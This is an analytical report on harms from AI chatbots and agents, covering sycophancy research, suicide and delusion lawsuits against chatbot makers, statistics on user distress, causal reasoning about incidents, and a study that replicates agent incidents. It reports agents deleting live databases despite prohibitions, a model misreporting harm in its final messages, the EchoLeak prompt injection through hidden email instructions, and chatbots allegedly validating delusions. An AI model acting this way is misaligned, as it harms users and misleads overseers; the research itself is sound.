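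Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions. That could catch a belief that grows stronger over one evening, but it might miss a decline spread over three months of separate conversations. To notice that decline, a developer would have to keep some record of the user over time, and this kind of memory might also deepen attachment. The developer would also have to monitor very private conversations more closely, and a false alarm could lead someone to stop confiding in anyone.

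### Whether users should get the warmth they want

Many people like agreeable chatbots, and arguably adults should get what they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others.

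But people do not always prefer more flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions above the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Kirk and colleagues' trial also suggests that people find a relationship-seeking chatbot less engaging after a month than they did at first, so a developer who trains on first impressions may not be giving users what they will want later.

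Some of the benefits are well supported. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing compared with that of students who didn't get the app. But in another study, daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot.

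Users' own reports of benefit are harder to assess. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one woman said her AI companion had helped her take her medication more regularly. A man said his had helped him cope with stress, after which he stopped his medication and therapy. Stopping them may have been fine for him, but his account alone isn't enough to tell whether he had recovered or made a dangerous decision.

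Restrictions can also hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide may protect its developer more than the user, who might be facing a long wait for a therapist or be unable to tell a relative. Coldness can do harm too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8 percent of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5 percent for the other versions. Zhao and colleagues found no harm to average mood from two weeks without AI, but their volunteers mostly used it for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about people who depend on a chatbot for comfort.

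This is a good argument against blanket refusals and suddenly cutting off existing users, but a much weaker defence of sycophancy, because a developer can change what a chatbot endorses without making it unkind or unavailable. A chatbot can tell a distressed woman that it is sorry about the quarrel with her sister and also that her sister may have a point. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models they trained to be warm also became more likely to agree with false beliefs, which suggests that developers would need to test whether a chatbot can be kind and still disagree.

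## Mental health: what the cases show about cause

Studies that test chatbots on volunteers usually last only a few weeks, so evidence about suicides and psychotic breakdowns has to come from elsewhere. Much of it comes from lawsuits, where both sides write to win, so most public accounts of the best-known deaths are one side's allegations. The exception among the well-known cases involves a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, and it seems never to have reached a court.

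### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa. A team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed it as a short course on body image, and it could only give replies that people had written in advance. The team tested it on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Over six months, the women with access to Tessa worried slightly less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

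In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close its helpline, where staff and volunteers had answered people for more than two decades. In May Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, and posted screenshots of its answers, which recommended weight loss, calorie counting and regular weighing. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that about 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that the charity hadn't seen such answers before.

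Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, had added a generative AI feature to answer questions. Its chief executive told NPR that this was part of a systems upgrade and that the contract allowed it. Advice to cut calories is ordinary on a fitness website but can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. The scripted version of Tessa could not have generated that advice.

The main cause was therefore an unchecked change to Tessa. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial on the new version, or even asked it the questions a person with an eating disorder would ask. Closing the helpline also left worried users with fewer people to turn to. Nobody has publicly reported an injury, so this appears to have been a near miss, although someone who relapsed after such a conversation might not have told anyone.

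### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after turning 14 in April 2023, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His mother alleges in her complaint that within four or five months he had become withdrawn and was spending more time alone in his bedroom, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother says she learned only afterwards that he had been in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot playing a character from Game of Thrones.

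Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She blamed the product's humanlike manner, its flattery, its memory and its encouragement of long conversations. She also said that the platform had no way to alert an adult when her son confided suicidal thoughts.

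Garcia says the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it, and again minutes before he died. Those words don't mention suicide, so a filter that checks one message at a time would probably let them through. But she says he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts before, and somebody who knew that could have read the last exchange very differently.

Character.AI replied that it had safety features for minors, including measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm", as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Google said it was "entirely separate" from the company and hadn't designed or managed the app. Character.AI later introduced a system to estimate users' ages and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

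The missing age check is a limited explanation for Setzer's case. Character.AI didn't verify users' ages, but its minimum age in the United States was 13 and Setzer was 14, so enforcing the rule wouldn't have kept him out. Knowing his age would have helped only if the company had also given 14-year-olds a different product, as it did after his death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so this was not a finding that the defects existed or caused the death. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court also couldn't consider what Google or Character.AI had done to address early concerns about the technology.

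The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle without a trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. They didn't disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Garcia had told the senators that she wasn't allowed to see her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets, and a settlement leaves such evidence private.

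Jiao and colleagues nevertheless coded the case's primary failure mode as overreliance or misleading humanlike design, with the lack of "crisis routing" as a contributing factor. They may well be right about the cause, but they relied on a 2024 newspaper report, and nobody has tested its account in court.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. By their account, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. They allege that it discouraged him from opening up to his mother and helped him plan his death.

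The case stands out because the parents allege that OpenAI's own systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the complaint, the company's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The parents also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

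If that is true, the detector worked but nothing happened as a result. At Kenwood High School, staff correctly cancelled an alert. In both cases, the organisation had the right information but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, ThePrint reported. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent.

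Most of these facts are compatible with the parents' account. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in its other messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT didn't start his illness, but the chatbot could still have contributed to it. Safeguards matter most for people who disclose such a history.

On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This makes the alleged mechanism plausible, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards weakened in Adam's conversations.

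In February, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated the case with similar suits and paused them until a judge was assigned. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Lawyers filed three more in October and expected those to join the coordinated proceeding. No court has ruled on what caused Adam's death.

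### Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had come to believe she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated this belief, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate is also suing and alleges that the chatbot never suggested he see a mental health professional.

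The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has admitted was excessively sycophantic for a few days that April. Adams's estate traces the problem to the model's release in 2024. It alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" before the release and that Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, approved it knowing that the safety tests had been cut short, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises signs of distress and guides people towards support.

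Adams was a third party, so no warning on the screen, age limit or consent form could have protected her.

This is the hardest of the four cases to judge. A person whose psychosis is already developing may talk to a chatbot for hours, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Soelberg posted videos of some of his conversations, and the Associated Press noted that the public ones contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. Lawyers for Adams's estate said OpenAI had refused to give them the full chat history. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the delusion began with something ChatGPT wrote or with something Soelberg told it.

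Both suits are ongoing, the one over Adams's death in the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco and the one over Soelberg's own death in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

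### Which causes the four cases involve

For Tessa, the table gives what people involved have publicly acknowledged. The other three rows contain allegations.

| Case | Design | Age checks | Escalation to a human | Company's own warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Generative AI added to a scripted course | Not at issue | Helpline closing | None reported |
| Setzer | Humanlike, romantic characters | No verification | No alert to an adult | Google staff raised general concerns in 2021 |
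| Raine | Long, intimate conversations that favoured engagement | The parents want mandatory checks | No alert, no end to the chat | 377 flagged messages |
| Soelberg | Agreement with delusions | Not at issue, he was an adult | No suggestion of professional help | Safety objections overruled |

The last column mixes general worries about a product with warnings about a particular user. Google's employees worried that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. A worry like that is weak evidence that a company could have prevented a particular death, since almost every product has raised general worries. Software flagging the same boy hundreds of times is much stronger evidence, if the count is accurate.

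Age checks are relevant to fewer cases than the publicity about teenagers suggests. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the suits, two of which involve minors, aged 16 and 17. The people who died in three of the others were 23, 26 and 48. Even a perfect age check could not have protected the adults unless it led to safeguards that covered them too.

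Escalation and design also appear as causes in cases involving adults. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived the attempt and alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Two of the plaintiffs who sued in October also survived and say they are recovering from psychosis. The problem extends beyond two companies' products. Atherton lists a Florida man whose delusions Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced before he died by suicide.

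### How many users show signs of distress

The most useful figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

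These figures include people whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app counts the same as someone who became suicidal while using it, and so does someone the chatbot persuaded to call a friend. OpenAI also has to use software to guess a person's state from text. When the company asked clinicians whether a chatbot's responses to such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

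Comparing OpenAI's weekly figure with ordinary surveys can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at unusually high or low risk of suicide. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. One person can appear in OpenAI's figure for many weeks but in the survey only once. Survey respondents also answer direct questions, while OpenAI sees only what users choose to type.

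Søren Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the clinical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most commonly worse delusions. That is about 0.07 percent of the patients, but it is likely an undercount, because psychiatrists who don't ask about chatbots are unlikely to record their use. A note that a patient's delusions grew worse during heavy use also doesn't show whether the worsening or the heavy use came first.

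Studies of conversations give more direct evidence of how chatbots might cause harm. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Romantic declarations and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in long conversations. The researchers note that such messages might prolong conversations or result from long ones. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can't show how common such messages or harms are among chatbot users.

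Anthropic's researchers examined a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and estimated that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a theory of persecution. This is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's figures are shares of people, so comparing them doesn't show which chatbot is safer.

### Why counting deaths can't settle the question

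With this many users, some would die by suicide whatever the product did. According to the World Health Organization, about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. For a rough illustration, suppose that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same rate. The table shows the result under three invented assumptions about the product's average effect.

| Assumed effect on the risk of suicide | Deaths among users in a year | Difference due to the product |
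|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 2% | 73,440 | 1,440 more deaths |
| None | 72,000 | 0 |
| Lowers it by 2% | 70,560 | 1,440 fewer deaths |

The rate among users probably differs from the rate for the world's population, because users differ in age, income and country. But even if it were half as high, each row would contain tens of thousands of deaths. Some of those people would have mentioned their plans to a chatbot they used every day. Fifty lawsuits, or even 500, could therefore arise whether ChatGPT raises the number of deaths, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

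The same arithmetic doesn't show that the companies are blameless, because an average can hide harm to some people and help for others. A product that caused 3,000 deaths and prevented 3,000 would leave the total number of deaths unchanged. The people it helped would have no reason to sue, but the families of those it killed would still have a legitimate complaint.

A high background rate also doesn't show what happened to one person. Many drivers die in crashes that have nothing to do with their brakes, but that is no defence if an investigator finds that a particular car's brakes had failed. In these cases, the closest equivalent to examining the car is reading the chat log.

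Plaintiffs and companies both try to get around the base rate by describing the person's life before the chatbot. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The group says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. OpenAI argued the opposite about Adam Raine, that he did have such a history. Having no such history does make an outside influence more likely, but families often don't know what a teenager is going through. Garcia, for example, didn't know about her son's chatbots until after he died. The lack of a known cause also isn't evidence for any particular cause.

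### Evidence that could show cause

Comparison groups are the obvious remedy, but they have to be enormous because suicide is rare. Suppose a new feature raised the yearly risk by 10 percent, from 9 to 9.9 in 100,000. If one million people had the feature and another million didn't, researchers would expect 99 deaths against 90, and chance often produces a gap that size. With 100 million people in each group, they would expect 9,900 against 9,000, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

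Nobody could ethically run such a trial, but companies release features to some users before others and withdraw them on known dates, which creates unplanned comparisons. A company could measure outcomes more common than death, such as messages about suicidal plans, before and after a change. It would have to publish the results even if they were unfavourable. Another obstacle is that OpenAI doesn't know which of its users have died, and hospitals don't know what their patients typed to chatbots.

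Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors gives researchers one way to test whether the chats caused harm. They could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with visits among 18- and 19-year-olds, before and after November 2025. If visits fell only in the younger group, that would be some evidence that the chats had done harm. But only a fraction of teenagers used the app, and many could switch to another chatbot, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

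A more practical design would use the logs to match each person who came to harm with users of the same age who had written similar things early on but recovered. Researchers could then check whether the chatbot had responded differently to the two groups, for example by agreeing more or mentioning family less. This would deal with much of the base-rate problem, because everyone in the study would have started out in similar distress. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the chatbot's responses also depend on what the user writes later.

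In a single case, the most valuable part of the log is the order of events. It can show whether the person or the chatbot first brought up a delusion or a plan, how the chatbot replied, and whether the person's next step followed from that reply. Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose suit is among the coordinated cases, kept a complete record of the three weeks in which he came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran classifiers that the company had helped develop on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and they flagged more than 85 percent for unwavering agreement.

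That is strong evidence of how ChatGPT behaved and that OpenAI had the means to notice. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened with a different chatbot, since Brooks might have found encouragement elsewhere. But he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it reassured him. It is reasonable to think an honest answer would have made a difference.

### Therapy chatbots that helped

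Some chatbots built for treatment have done well in trials. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 students either Woebot, a scripted chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group.

In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based fully on generative AI. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders access to Therabot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a fairer measure of the benefit than the widely reported 51 percent drop in symptoms, because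 people on the waiting list improved too.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform because the people on it know they are getting nothing. The trial can't show whether Therabot worked better than a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot would have in the same conditions.

Those conditions were very different from a teenager using a chatbot alone at home. The developers had trained Therabot on therapy dialogues that they wrote with clinicians. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the people at the centre of the lawsuits. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. Even a chatbot designed by specialists needed human supervision, so the good results were due to both the chatbot and its supervisors.

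It would therefore be wrong to cite Therabot in defence of ChatGPT or Character.AI, or to cite the lawsuits as proof that no chatbot can treat depression. Evidence about the right product can also go out of date. When Tessa began to give dieting advice, NEDA could still cite a randomised trial of 700 women, but those women had used the scripted version.

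## Whether the same causes recur and whether they made the difference

The phrase "weak controls" describes three incidents that have little in common: an unchecked change to a chatbot, a HK$200 million loss through one employee and the deletion of a database in nine seconds. This could mean that AI keeps causing harm in the same way, or only that the phrase is broad enough to fit almost any accident.

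### The three areas compared

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each cause contributed to harm, not how common the cause is. "Strong" means that logs, internal documents, rulings or controlled tests support the claim. "Moderate" means there are a few clear cases that may not be typical, and "weak" means the evidence is mostly allegations or guesses. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several causes one step higher or lower.

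| Cause | Fraud | Commerce | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | Strong for advertiser checks, moderate for call-backs and payment delays | Strong | Moderate for Tessa, weak for the deaths |
| Overtrust | Weak, since most victims trusted a supposed person | Moderate, with support from experiments on other tasks | Weak, apart from one detailed chat log |
| Poor design | Weak | Moderate | Strong for small effects on judgement and attachment, weak for the deaths |
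| Model error | Weak, since the software mostly did what criminals wanted | Strong | Moderate |
| Malicious use | Strong | Weak | None in the chatbot cases |

Weak controls are the only cause with at least moderate support in every column, but the term means something different in each. In fraud, the missing control is usually a check on a person or a payment, and the bank or platform that could run it may have no connection to the AI system. In commerce, it is a limit on what a company's own software may promise or delete. In mental health, it is a procedure for acting on signs that a user is in danger. Fixing one of these gaps doesn't fix the others, since a call-back rule for payments doesn't limit what a coding agent can delete.

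Overtrust hardly applies to fraud, where most victims were deceived about who they were dealing with. It is also hard to apply to mental health, because a person with psychosis may have no doubts to act on, and Allan Brooks raised his doubts with the chatbot itself.

Malicious use is absent from the chatbot cases, but it would be a main cause in the mental health column if that column included distress over fake nude pictures. The ratings therefore depend partly on how each area is defined.

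Poor design is also hard to separate from model error. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on industrial safety, argues that more and more losses come from interactions among components that all work as designed. The PocketOS deletion nearly fits this description. The token, the delete command and the backups all worked as the hosting company had designed them, and only the agent's guess was an error.

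### From "present in the reports" to "cause"

People who read incident reports and conclude that missing controls cause AI harm are relying on an argument like this:

1. In many harmful incidents, a certain control was missing.
2. With the control in place, the harm would probably not have happened.
3. A condition without which harm would probably not have happened is a contributing cause.
4. So the missing control is a recurring cause, and adding it elsewhere would prevent similar harm.

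The first premise is true of the cases in all three areas, and the third is nearly true by definition. The argument is weakest in its second premise and in its final step, which generalises from past incidents to other organisations.

Hindsight makes the second premise look stronger than it is. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that people tend to judge an event as more predictable and inevitable once it has happened, and that knowing the outcome makes it harder to imagine others. After any loss, somebody can name a check that would have stopped it. If Arup had required a call-back and the criminals had got past it, investigators would have pointed to the lack of a second approver. Since investigators would find a missing control whether or not controls matter, finding one is no evidence that they do.

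Careful coding doesn't remove this problem. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) applies the but-for test to traits of the AI systems in cases from the AI Incident Database. The analysts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), but analysts who know how a case ended can share the same hindsight bias. The paper also concedes that the test can't establish causation as a controlled experiment would.

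Incident reports also leave out organisations that had the same gap and came to no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies give coding agents access to their live systems. In one year, 100 of them lose a database, and 90 of those had given the agent an unrestricted token.

| | If 9,000 companies use unrestricted tokens | If 5,000 companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions with an unrestricted token | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) |
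| Deletions without one | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) |

The 100 incident reports would be identical in both cases, even though the tokens make no difference in the first and are associated with nine times the risk in the second.

Even a ninefold difference might have another explanation, such as general carelessness, which could lead a company both to hand out powerful tokens and to lose data in other ways. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using the E-value to measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole difference. If the risk is *R* times as high with the gap as without it, the factor would have to multiply the chance of the gap and the chance of the harm each by at least *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)). For a ninefold risk that is about 17.5, which is probably too much for carelessness to explain, but for a doubled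 risk it is only 3.4.

Using this formula requires knowing how many organisations have the gap. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests getting such figures from deployers' own audit data and from logs of failures caught in time. Aviation has a mature confidential system for collecting reports of near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

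A third difficulty is that the label depends on where the analyst stops asking why. In the PocketOS case, the label is model error if the analyst stops at the agent's wrong guess, weak control if they stop at the token's broad permissions, and poor design if they stop at the unclear page for creating tokens. All three labels are true, and each belongs in a different row of the table.

Hospitals have struggled for decades to look beyond a single cause when they analyse incidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls the habit of searching for a single cause "root cause seduction", and notes that analyses often stop at human error without asking what lay behind it. The instructions for studies of AI incidents can also lead analysts to stop early. The codebook that Li and colleagues used defines a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally contributed to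 the harm", which favours whatever happened last.

Suicide is especially ill-suited to this kind of analysis. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 articles on how community mental health services investigate patients' suicides. Root cause analysis was the dominant method, but one of the reviewed studies concluded that investigators in mental health services rarely find root causes, and that the method does not suit rare, complex events such as suicide. Those investigators worked inside the health service and had much more information than a researcher who codes a chatbot user's death from a newspaper story.

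### Barriers that fail together

Safety engineers have a partial answer to the charge of hindsight. The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each barrier has holes, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* says "open and close at random", and a hazard causes harm only when the holes in every slice line up. If accidents happen this way, investigators should expect to find a failed barrier after every one. Each failed barrier is also a but-for cause, because any of them could have stopped the harm.

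This shows that a missing control can be a real cause, even though someone always finds one missing. It doesn't show which control is most worth adding, which depends heavily on whether the controls tend to fail together.

Suppose a company has three checks on large payments. The employee who receives a request decides whether it looks genuine, a manager asks the employee about it, and the bank phones the company and reaches the same employee. Each check misses 10 percent of fraudulent requests. If the checks fail independently, one in 1,000 fraudulent requests gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

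But all three checks depend on one person. Suppose that 5 percent of fakes are good enough to convince the employee completely, and that all three checks then fail. For each check still to miss 10 percent overall, it must miss a share *q* of the remaining fakes, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10. That makes *q* about 0.053. The share of fakes that gets past all three checks is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

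or about one in 20. That is 50 times the first estimate. Someone who tested the checks one at a time wouldn't notice, because each would still catch 90 percent.

A fourth check that consults the same employee would make almost no difference. A call to the finance director's usual number would cut the losses to about one in 200, even with the same 10 percent error rate, because it does not depend on the employee.

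Dung and Mai (2025) describe the extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection.

Real safeguards often share a weakness. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from an American health agency, describes three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. In an emergency, a hurried technician may mislabel the x-ray, nobody may mark the patient's skin, and the surgeon may meet the patient for the first time in the operating room. PocketOS's database and its visible backups also shared a weakness, because one command removed both.

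Companies that use one AI model to check another may create the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, the second and third tend to miss the flaws that the first tends to introduce. It cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents running 23 different models produced 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same ways.

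Some safety researchers think the cheese metaphor itself encourages the mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that the metaphor presents failure as random, when organisations often create the conditions for disaster through their own practices. A company that rushes a launch, for example, may skip testing, staff training and outside review all at once. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't undermine the idea that each barrier mattered. It also gives investigators a reason to look for a decision that weakened several barriers together.

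### What an investigator needs to know

Finding a shared weakness takes more detail than most public reports contain. Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator would need when an incident involves an AI agent. Their framework covers system factors as well as the contextual factors and cognitive errors seen at PocketOS. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, the feedback it learned from, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Cognitive errors are divided into failures to notice something, interpret it, choose a sensible action and carry it out.

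To tell these causes apart, they want three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs:** the instructions the agent received, the pages and files it read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times attached.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model, a record of recent changes and, in serious cases, enough access to run the incident again.
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

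Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. People outside Microsoft can't tell from public information whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's request, or recognized the difference and complied anyway. Those two errors may need different repairs, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

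This information would help investigators a great deal in deciding where to stop asking why, because they could follow the chain of causes and mark each step as known or guessed. It would help less with hindsight, because even a complete log only records what happened with every condition in place. Investigators would still have to imagine what would have happened if one of those conditions had been absent.

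### ROGUE-AI: rebuilding incidents with a matched control

An experiment can replace some of that imagination. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues tested reported causes by rebuilding incidents offline and putting AI agents in the same situations again. They call the method ROGUE-AI.

They started with 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, and two reports contradicted their sources. In one of those, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished television season, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Of the 199 incidents that suited the method, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker.

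The researchers treat each report as a claim that a particular hazard made harm more likely. They build two copies of the situation that are meant to differ only in the hazard, then measure

effect of the hazard = (harm rate with the hazard) − (harm rate without it).

In one of their cases, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, while the customer had forbidden changes. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site used the same database. In the rebuilt version, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search function. The program's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. Across the models, agents destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control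 sessions.

AI agents did most of the building, which kept the cost to about $3.28 per replication. A model from a different company reviewed each build, and ordinary code inspected the files, records and messages at the end to determine whether harm had occurred. The agents' own accounts were not used, which was wise because one of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

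The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek at least three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it.

This is much better evidence than a but-for judgement, because the control shows what happens without the hazard. The sessions with the hazard also include comparison cases that incident reports omit, in which the hazard was present but no harm followed. These cases made up between 67 and 82 percent of the sessions with the hazard, so the hazard was usually not enough by itself to cause harm.

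The study's headline figure, that it reproduced the harm in 89 percent of replications, needs more caution because it counts every replication in which any model caused the harm at least once. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications showed a statistically significant difference, 23 showed some harm but no significant difference, and 51 showed no harm. The other two had no control. The researchers later produced harm in 39 of the 51, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 by revising the replication, for example by restoring a detail of the product or allowing the agent more steps.

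Harm rates depended mostly on the situation. Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variance, differences between types of root cause 18 percent, and differences between models 2 percent. The first two figures presumably overlap, because each replication belongs to at least one type. A label such as "unchecked authority" is therefore of fairly little help in judging how dangerous a particular setup is, and the rows of the cross-area table are unlikely to help much either.

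The choice of model can still matter despite the 2 percent figure, which comes from comparing five fairly recent models. On 39 of the 108 replications, some of these models caused harm and others didn't. The 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated suggest that progress in models has removed some mistakes. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of sessions on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five.

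### Which changes lowered harm

For each model, Wang and colleagues took 7 to 11 of the replications in which it most often caused harm and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
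| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Repeating a rule helped much less than telling the agent what was about to go wrong. In the Replit case, the successful note was a warning that the tests would delete the live database. This supports the PocketOS founder's complaint that written instructions to an agent are only advisory.

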